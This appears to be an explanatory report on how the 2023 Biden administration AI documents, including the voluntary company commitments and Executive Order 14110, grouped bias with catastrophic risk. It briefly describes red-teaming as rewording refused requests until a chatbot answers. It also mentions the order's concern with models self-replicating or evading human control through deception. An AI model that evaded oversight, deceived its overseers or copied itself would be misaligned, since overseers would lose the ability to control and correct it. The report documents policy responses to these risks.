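# How 2023 US government AI documents grouped bias with catastrophic risk, and how the grouping fed the charge of censorship

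## What "AI safety" meant in Washington before July 2023

In 2023 the administration of US President Joe Biden set out its approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in two main documents. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and in October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Both documents covered catastrophic risk, the danger of mass harm from AI through biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control. They also covered deceptive content and bias harms, meaning AI's unfair treatment of people or groups, either in decisions such as hiring or in the text a model produces about them. This report uses "bundling" to mean placing such different harms under one heading, definition, test or institution. Some critics concluded from the bundling that government AI safety policy was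 a way to control what AI systems may output. This claim, the censorship charge, drew on existing meanings of the word "safety".

### Three uses of "safety"

For researchers who worry about very capable future systems, AI safety means preventing a catastrophe. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers thought other risks mattered too. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation among the immediate risks that people were already grappling with.

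Civil rights advocates and researchers on algorithmic fairness are more concerned with harm that AI systems already do to particular people. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) gives a typical example. An algorithm for deploying police kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even where crime was not highest, because it relied on past arrest data and its own earlier predictions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains that people who study such cases want the word "safety" to cover these harms too, because using it only for human extinction implies that discrimination in law enforcement is not a safety issue for the people subjected to it.

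The two groups argued publicly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues accept that the picture of two camps shaped the debate, but they consider it a caricature, since both sides want regulation and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously.

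Philosophers have since tried to settle the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By this definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation counts along with work on bioterrorism. They also show that many researchers and organisations talk as though only catastrophe from future systems counted. They care about the definition partly for political reasons, because the boundary of a field affects whom the public and policymakers treat as its experts.

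The remaining use of "safety" is older and comes from internet companies. "Trust and safety" is their name for the teams and rules they use to moderate users' content and conduct. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues recount in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* that the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999, which offered escrow services and customer support. "Trust" meant trust among buyers and sellers and in eBay itself, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. The field has since grown to cover child exploitation, terrorism, fraud, hate speech, misinformation and disinformation (false content spread to deceive). Citron and Waldman (2026) write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work.

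Part of that work is deciding which lawful posts stay up, and American politicians had argued about those decisions for years before ChatGPT appeared. Anyone who knew "safety" from that argument could easily hear "AI safety" as more of the same, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the two in a June 2023 essay. Inside the companies, though, AI safety was separate from trust and safety work. In a *Science* editorial that summer, excerpted by the Social Science Research Council as *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their trust and safety teams.

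### Two federal documents that already covered bias

Nelson had a stake in the matter. As acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, she had led the work on the Blueprint. The office published it in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. It consists of five principles:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
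- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- human alternatives, consideration and fallback

The principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Under the discrimination principle, the office asked developers to use representative data, test for disparities between groups before and after release, and publish the results where possible. Under the safety principle, it asked them to test systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and keep open the option of not releasing them.

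Safety and discrimination therefore had separate headings, but the office described the five principles as "purposefully overlapping". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads the first principle, "safe and effective systems", as also covering discrimination and bias. The examples under that heading support this reading. They include the policing algorithm, a hospital model that predicted sepsis less well than its designer claimed and raised false alarms, and apps that make fake nude images of real people, most often women. None involves mass casualties or a system escaping human control.

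One example in the Blueprint bears directly on the later charge of censorship. A social media platform's automated moderation had silenced Black users who quoted racist messages to criticise them, because the software could not tell the criticism from the original. The Blueprint thus counted the wrongful removal of speech as a safety failure, and it named freedom of speech among the rights that automated systems should respect. It also stated that it was non-binding and was not US government policy.

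The other document was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, before Biden took office. NIST defined risk in the usual way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it counted harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. An organisation can therefore use the same procedure for a wrongly refused loan and an explosion at a chemical plant.

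The framework's umbrella term is "trustworthy". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework published separately, lists seven characteristics that make up a trustworthy system.

| Characteristic | What it requires, in brief |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so |
| **Safe** | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment |
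| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks, unauthorised access and unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves |
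| **Fair, with harmful bias managed** | The organisation addresses harmful bias and discrimination |

"Safe" is second on this list and "fair" is last, and their definitions have little in common. NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international technical standard. Its safety advice resembles advice about aircraft or medical equipment: simulate, test in realistic conditions, monitor in real time, and keep the ability to shut the system down. NIST was less certain about fairness, because ideas of what is fair differ between cultures and applications. It distinguished between systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society, statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples, and bias in how people think about and interpret a system's output. All three can arise without any prejudice or intent to discriminate. A hiring model that marked down women would not count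 as "fair" but could still meet the definition of "safe".

NIST also wrote that risks of serious injury or death call for "the most urgent prioritization and most thorough ...". It left each organisation to decide how much risk was acceptable and how to trade one characteristic against another, though it warned that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. The framework grouped harms under one risk procedure and one idea of trustworthiness, but defined safety narrowly.

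### What a commitment and an executive order can require

Neither document could compel a company to do anything. Nor can a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise with no statute behind it. The company may withdraw the promise, and the government cannot fine it simply for breaking it, though its reputation may suffer. The one legal constraint is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) general ban on deceptive business practices, which a company may violate if it tells the public it tests its products in a certain way and does not. The White House's *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the July promises as one step, with an executive order and legislation still to come.

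An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, and its authority comes from the Constitution or from powers that Congress has granted by statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order because neither source gave him that power. An order usually affects private companies indirectly, when an agency writes a rule under an existing statute, changes the conditions on which the government buys products, or enforces existing law more actively. Where a statute allows it, an order can also lead to direct demands on companies. Executive Order 14110, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from some AI developers. A president cannot create a new crime by executive order, and a later president can revoke the order.

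The 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reflects these limits. It requires agencies to follow its principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, including the FTC, so the president's direct instructions did not cover the body best placed to police a broken promise.

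Existing law also covered the different harms unevenly. Civil rights statutes already prohibited discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, whether a person or a program made the decision. In April 2023 the Justice Department's civil rights division, the FTC and two other agencies jointly pledged to uphold fairness and equality as automated systems spread. TPM's *Biden's Executive Order Puts Civil Rights In The Middle* places that pledge among the steps leading from the Blueprint to the order. No federal statute required a developer to check, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary promise on bias therefore added to companies' existing legal duties, while companies that made one on catastrophic risk had almost no other obligations.

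### Red-teaming

Both 2023 documents relied on red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The name comes from military exercises and computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. Testers begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the threat model in red-teaming as closely matching the conditions of real use, so the tester plays an ill-intentioned user. Someone testing a chatbot types requests it ought to refuse, rewords or disguises them when it refuses, and records which ones it answers. The developer can then retrain the model or add a filter, and the testers try again. Red-teaming can prove that a system has a flaw but not that it has none, because testers may miss flaws in the time they have.

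Safety evaluations follow much the same procedure whatever the harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemical compounds as two things an evaluation might look for. A chemist can say whether the instructions would work, but reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is biased, so an evaluation that covers both needs different experts and different standards of proof for each.

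Washington put the method to broad use in May 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced a public evaluation of AI models at DEF CON, one of the world's largest hacker conventions, on a platform built by Scale AI. Thousands of participants were to explore how far the models matched the principles of the Blueprint and of the NIST framework. A technique from computer security would therefore also be used to check for discrimination, an example of the grouping two months before the companies made their commitments. The administration's concern at that point was with existing and near-term technology. An official in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) told reporters that it wanted a frank discussion with company heads about risks in "current and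 near-term AI development".

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2023

- **4 October 2022:** The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **26 January 2023:** NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
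- **4 May 2023:** Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House announces the DEF CON test, which CSET's *Summer of AI Action* lists as "public red-teaming".
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **August 2023:** Hackers and members of the public test AI models at DEF CON.
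- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The UK's AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park. In a speech timed to coincide with it, which Chen (2023) quotes in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Harris calls for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

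## How the July 2023 voluntary commitments grouped the risks

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had agreed to eight commitments, which the administration set out in a short document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The document explains three principles on a covering page, then lists the commitments under the same three headings. The administration also issued a fact sheet that paraphrased the commitments. Critics later quoted the fact sheet, which differs from the commitments in several places.

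| Heading | Commitment, in brief | Harms it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-team new models | Weapons, cyber attacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias |
| Safety | 2. Share information with other companies and governments | "Trust and safety risks", dangerous capabilities, evasion of safeguards |
| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Theft and leaks |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Vulnerabilities, unsafe behaviour |
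| Trust | 5. Mark AI-made audio and images | Confusion about where content came from |
| Trust | 6. Publish reports on new models | Dangerous capabilities, unfairness, bias |
| Trust | 7. Research societal risks | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to children |
| Trust | 8. Build AI for social goals such as cancer detection | None in particular |

The headings sort the companies' tasks better than they sort the harms. Bias and dangerous capabilities each appear under both Safety and Trust.

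### Five risks in one test

In commitment 1 the companies promised to red-team their new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to five things:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to design or acquire
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
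- the effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The commitments bundle the risks most clearly here, by putting bias and catastrophic risk under one heading, Safety, and into one testing programme. The five items have equal standing, whereas NIST had put risks of serious injury or death first. The covering page also groups these harms in its statement that companies should assess their systems' "potential biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks".

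The last item still differs in kind from the other four. Those describe things a model might do or help a person do, which a tester can try to make happen. "Societal risks" is a category of effects, and the document contains no definition of it beyond the two examples. One tester might check whether a model rates the same job application differently when the applicant's name changes. Another might count stereotypes in the stories it writes. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, and a company could keep its promise by running either.

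The rest of commitment 1 is mostly about security. The companies accepted that red-teaming was essential for successful products, public confidence and protection against "significant national security threats". They also promised research on how AI systems reach decisions and on making them harder to misuse. The commitment covers bias only through the list and the general phrase "societal risks". It did not require a company to change a model's answers after finding bias in them, or to hold back a model that could help with a weapon.

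### "Trust and safety" beside dangerous capabilities

In commitment 2 the companies agreed to work towards sharing information about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". They also agreed to set up or join a forum to develop safety standards for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as any existing model. The commitment cites the NIST framework, which also covers fairness, as an example of such a standard. This groups the risks through an institution, since the same forum could deal with both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

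The document doesn't define "trust and safety". In commitment 2 the drafters may have used the phrase loosely, to combine two of their own headings. That reading is less plausible for commitment 7, in which the companies promise in one sentence to empower "trust and safety teams", advance AI safety research and privacy, and protect children. A reader who already distrusted internet companies' content moderators would therefore find them in a government document on AI safety, though with no instructions about what they should remove.

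Bias does not appear in the two Security commitments. The first concerns model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. Companies promised to protect unreleased weights but remained free to publish them. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an annotated copy of the fact sheet by the think tank Center for a New American Security, includes Paul Scharre's comment that this is "a gaping hole." Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that July, and an "uncensored" version of one variant appeared online within a day. Once weights are public, other people can remove a developer's safeguards against any kind of harm.

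### Watermarks and the missing word "misinformation"

Commitment 5 of the July text, under Trust, covers provenance and watermarking, meaning records or embedded signals that show where content came from and whether AI made it. This is the nearest provision to the promise to fight misinformation that a common summary attributes to the companies. The text does not use the words "misinformation" or "disinformation".

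The companies agreed to develop watermarking or provenance systems for audio and visual content from their new models, and tools to check whether a given item came from those models. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Content that is easily distinguished from reality is exempt, as are the default voices of AI assistants.

A watermark of this kind doesn't show whether content is true. AI-made pictures of real and invented events would both have one. A false article would have none, even if a chatbot wrote it, because the commitment doesn't cover text. Caleb Withers of CNAS regretted that omission, since the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. He also warned that people could defeat most watermarks by editing the content.

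The concern with deception is more visible in what others wrote about the commitment. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), explained that watermarking "reduces the dangers of fraud and deception". The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) went further and introduced the commitment with a warning that AI-made content threatens "society's shared sense of reality". This worry about misinformation is the firm's own interpretation.

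### What the companies promised about bias, and what the fact sheet added

In Commitment 6, the companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and "societal risks such as fairness and bias". Bias and dangerous capabilities appear in the same report, but companies could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception does not extend to bias, presumably because a finding that a model stereotypes people is of little use to an attacker.

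Commitment 7 deals with bias most directly but has the weakest wording. In its title, the companies promise to "prioritize research" on societal risks, including how to avoid harmful bias and discrimination. Below the title, they "recognize the importance" of avoiding these and commit "generally" to the list of activities that begins with trust and safety teams, but they do not promise that their models will be unbiased.

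The administration described the commitments in stronger terms. On the covering page it wrote that companies' duty to earn trust "means ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination". In the fact sheet it referred to the "insidiousness and prevalence of these dangers" and added that "the companies commit to rolling out AI that mitigates them". It thus presented a promise to do research as a promise about products. This matters for the censorship charge because a company can study bias without changing a model's output, but a product that mitigates bias may have to give different answers.

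The fact sheet's sentence on testing separates security risks from societal ones more than commitment 1 does. It names biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of "the most significant sources of AI risks" and then adds AI's "broader societal effects". The fact sheet omits self-replication and tool use, two of the items closest to the fear of losing control of AI. It gives more space to discrimination than the commitments do, and mentions it again in its closing list of other Biden administration actions.

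### Scope, enforcement and later signatories

The fact sheet also omits the commitments' limit on scope. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Commitment 1 therefore did not require red-teaming for any model on the market in July 2023. Tim Fist of CNAS noted that the commitments also seemed to exclude narrower systems. Those systems include much of what civil rights advocates worried about, such as software that screens job applicants or predicts crime. The bias test applied to future general-purpose models, the same ones that raised the fear of catastrophe.

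The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* found no enforcement mechanism, but noted that the FTC had said it would watch generative AI companies' public statements. WilmerHale observed that the commitments set no common tests or benchmarks for red-teaming, and no required frequency or level of detail for reporting. For bias, the document has no measure of unfairness, no list of groups to compare and no threshold for failure, and it has no threshold for biological risk either.

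Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several did not build frontier models, and the administration adjusted the text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. The five red-teaming items now applied "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so the maker of an image generator could reasonably skip testing for self-replication. The item on bias kept its wording and its place at the end of the list. The new fact sheet referred to the "potential magnitude" of bias, where the earlier one had referred to its "insidiousness".

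Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks* described the companies as committed to ensuring that nobody uses AI's power "for destructive purposes", which fits the items on weapons much better than those on bias.

### How far the companies kept their promises

Early reviews of the commitments were mixed. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking after a year, but it was unclear how much difference the commitments had made. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies technically met most commitments, often weakly. Microsoft and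 Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, though Meta replied that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor.

The most detailed study came later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming and 55% on societal-risk research. The indicators most relevant to bundling are these:

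| Commitment | Indicator | Companies that met it, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| 1 | External red-teaming | 8 |
| 1 | Red-teaming of all five risk areas | 2 |
| 6 | Reporting of safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 |
| 6 | Reporting on societal risks | 7 |
| 7 | Empowered trust and safety team | 2 |
| 7 | AI safety research | 12 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering the whole red-teaming list. Among the other large developers, Amazon and Meta showed no evidence of testing for self-replication or the effects of tool use, Google showed none for tool use, and Microsoft showed none for autonomy or self-replication. Bias was not what kept these companies from full credit. Amazon had described red-teaming for fairness, and Google for societal risks.

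Wang and colleagues based the 55% score for societal-risk research on four indicators: trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and child protection. None of them measures research on bias, although bias is in the commitment's title. When Adobe pointed to its work on fairness, the scorers declined to count it as AI safety research. The scorers, who added the word "misinformation" themselves, gave a company credit for its trust and safety team only if it showed that the team had the resources and authority to address risks "such as bias and misinformation".

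When the scorers assessed commitment 6, they let "societal risks" cover very different kinds of harm. Meta reported on cybersecurity, child safety and weapons but not on fairness, and did not get the point for societal risks. OpenAI did get it, for assessing weapons risks and effects on occupations. Cohere earned the point by publishing tests for toxicity and bias, but the scorers would not accept those tests as safety evaluations because they did not cover severe dangers. In practice, some companies that had signed the same list reported on different halves of it.

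These scores measure disclosure, so a company may have done more than it published. That excuse is weaker for red-teaming, because the companies promised in commitment 1 to disclose their procedures.

The commitments outlasted the administration that obtained them, at least formally. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its transparency page in early 2025. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* lists both the pledge to share information on AI risks and the pledge to research bias among the deletions. The headline of People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) mentions only bias. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour its commitments.

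## What Executive Order 14110 joined and what it kept apart

Executive Order 14110 came three months after the July commitments. Its 36 pages in the Federal Register mainly set tasks and deadlines for federal departments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read all of it the next day, concluded that it mostly demands reports, nearly all from within the government. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, also classes the order as applying mainly to government. Only section 4.2 placed a direct duty on AI developers, and it concerns catastrophic risk. Bias and disinformation appear beside national security in the order's introduction, and bias also appears in one important definition.

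### Where the order joined the risks

The order's title puts the risks under a single label, "safe, secure, and trustworthy", whereas the July commitments had separate headings for Safety, Security and Trust, each with its own tasks. The order gives 33 lettered definitions in Section 3, including ones for "omics" and "self-healing network", but none for safety, security, trustworthiness, bias or disinformation. A reader who knew NIST's framework, where fairness is part of trustworthiness, could reasonably take the title to cover discrimination as well as biological weapons.

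In Section 1, a statement of purpose, Biden warns that irresponsible use of AI could "exacerbate societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". The same sentence also lists lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. It attributes all these harms to irresponsible use, but lists national security separately from "societal harms". The section gives no agency a task. The word "disinformation" does not appear again in the order, and "misinformation" does not appear at all. Mowshowitz complained that the section mentioned threats to national security but not existential risk.

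The definition of red-teaming in section 3(d) matters more, because later sections depend on it. It describes structured tests, often carried out with the developer's help, that look for weaknesses such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. This covers both a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent and one that writes insulting stories about an ethnic group. The July commitments listed bias as a separate item at the end of their red-teaming list. The order puts discriminatory outputs in the same example as harmful ones, and it doesn't define "harmful".

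Section 8, on consumers, patients, passengers and students, contains two smaller groupings, neither of which concerns weapons or loss of control. It required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an "AI safety program" to record clinical errors caused by AI, including harm "through bias or discrimination". It also required the Department of Education to write a toolkit that included advice on designing AI systems "to enhance trust and safety". That phrase probably does not refer to content moderation here, because the passage is about schools.

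### Eight principles and eight sections

Section 2 lists eight principles, each with a matching section of tasks later in the order. Safety and equity are separate principles. Under 2(a), AI "must be safe and secure", which requires testing before use and attention to the "most pressing security risks". Biden names biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and other national security dangers. He does not name bias there, but he asks for systems that are "ethically developed" and comply with federal law, which includes civil rights law.

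Under 2(d), AI policy must be consistent with the administration's work on equity and civil rights. Biden refers to harm already done "from hiring to housing to healthcare" and cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the NIST framework and his earlier order on racial equity. He asks for "robust technical evaluations" here too, though for a different purpose.

| Principle | Section that carries it out | Does that section mention bias or discrimination? |
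|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Safety and security | 4 | No |
| 2(b) Innovation and competition | 5 | No |
| 2(c) Workers | 6 | No |
| 2(d) Equity and civil rights | 7 | Yes, throughout |
| 2(e) Consumers | 8 | Yes, mainly in health care and education |
| 2(f) Privacy | 9 | No |
| 2(g) Government's own use of AI | 10 | Yes, for systems that agencies use |
| 2(h) Leadership abroad | 11 | No |

*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) points out that Section 4 is the longest in the order. The section takes up about eight Federal Register pages. In it, Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to energy and other infrastructure. Agencies with authority over infrastructure such as power and banking had to assess how AI could make it more vulnerable.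 Agencies that fund life-science research were to make grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Other parts deal with foreign customers of American cloud companies, models whose weights are public, and government data that might help someone build a weapon.

Mowshowitz praised section 4.1, which gives NIST its main tasks, for concentrating on serious misuse "without shoehorning in any everything bagel concerns". He is right about the section's examples, cybersecurity and biosecurity. But NIST also had to develop a companion to its risk framework that would address generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The framework itself covers fairness, so section 4 included bias by reference, without naming it.

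Section 7, on civil rights, takes up about three pages. Its tasks concern decisions about people:

- **Courts and policing:** The attorney general was to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prisons and forensic analysis.
- **Public benefits:** The health and agriculture departments were to advise states on automated systems that decide who gets help. The advice was to cover ways to detect unjust denials and to appeal to a human reviewer.
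- **Hiring:** The secretary of labor was to publish guidance within a year for federal contractors that use AI to hire.
- **Housing and credit:** The housing department was to explain how existing law applies to software that screens tenants. Biden encouraged two financial regulators to consider making the firms they oversee check their lending models for bias.

He also encouraged the federal board that sets accessibility standards to look at systems that track a person's gaze, gait or hand movements, because these may treat disabled people unequally. Mowshowitz noticed that the section relies on existing powers and laws. Much of it refers to "unlawful discrimination", so it did not change the legal standard set by Congress and the courts. The section does not use the terms "dual-use foundation model" or "red-teaming", and nothing in it concerns the views a chatbot expresses. It comes closest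 to speech in a task on housing and credit advertisements, which may break the law if an algorithm steers them away from a protected group.

### The reporting duty on developers

*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the order noteworthy because it imposes some obligations directly on private companies. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model".

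Section 3(k) defines that term. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

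- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The definition does not mention bias, discrimination or false content. The words "such as" before the list leave room for other dangers, but only those that pose a serious risk on a national scale. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous uses, so a company could not avoid the duty by training its chatbot to refuse questions about weapons.

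Nobody can be certain before training what a model will be able to do, so the duty also needed a measurable trigger. Biden told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions and supplied interim ones in section 4.2(b). The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second and met a minimum network speed. A cluster at that limit would need about twelve days at full theoretical speed to reach 10²⁶ operations.

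The main threshold was above the models of the time. Morrison Foerster calculates that 10²⁶ operations is about 318 times the computing used for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The firm also cites an official's reported remark that the government had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably include the next generation. Mowshowitz thought there was some chance that GPT-4 already exceeded it. One reader told him the threshold was unreasonably high for a duty only to tell the government about a training run. Mowshowitz answered that a much lower threshold would have been a strategic error, because it would have affected companies beyond the major laboratories and provoked a worse reaction.

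The thresholds and the definition do not fully match. Section 4.2(b) applies the duty to "any model" above a threshold, but the required reports concern only dual-use foundation models. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the likely explanation was that any model above a threshold also meets the definition. This is plausible for a very large chatbot but less so for a biology model, which could pass 10²³ operations and still be smaller and more specialised than the definition requires. Covington, another law firm, expected the rules to leave most AI systems unaffected, but warned that the department could widen their scope because it controlled the technical conditions.

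### A national defence law as the basis

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War to secure goods and services for national defence. The order does not specify which part of the act it uses. Covington thought it was most likely a provision on investigations and reports that lets the president obtain information to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) and located the authority in Title VII of the act. A later Lawfare article contrasts this with Title I, which holds the act's main powers to compel companies. Biden used the act to ask companies for information, but not to direct what they built.

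Some critics doubted that the act went even that far. Morrison Foerster considered it an open question whether these disclosures were close enough to "national defense" as the act defines it. Twenty states, led by Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, wrote to the commerce secretary. According to Reyes, they argued that the act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology.

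The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, described the order as driven by concern about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination, with reporting powers taken from a law on national defence. This is partly fair to the order as a whole, since section 1 begins with societal harms. It is less accurate for section 4.2, which used the defence law, because that section deals with weapons, cyber attacks and the security of the models themselves.

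### What companies had to report

A company covered by section 4.2 had to report three kinds of information:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

For red-teaming, the drafters wrote one rule for the period before NIST issued guidance and another for afterwards. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any tests it had carried out in four areas:

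- lowering the barrier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them
- using "software or tools to influence real or virtual events"
- self-replication or propagation

These correspond closely to the first four of the five items that companies had promised in July to test for. When Biden turned a version of that promise into a legal duty, he left the fifth item, "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", out of the interim list.

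In the third area, "influence real or virtual events" more likely refers to tool use, because the item in the same place on the July list was tool use, including control of physical systems. An AI agent that operates a pump or moves money between accounts influences real events in this sense. A suspicious reader might take the phrase to mean propaganda, and it is loose enough to include an agent that runs fake social media accounts. Even then, the company would have to report what its model could do, and would not have to restrict anyone's opinions.

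The order requires a company to report the results of any testing "that the company has conducted". It does not require the company to do any testing, although Covington describes it as requiring red-teaming. It also sets no pass mark and does not let the government block a release. Mowshowitz summarised the rule as "do whatever you want", provided that the company tells the government about it.

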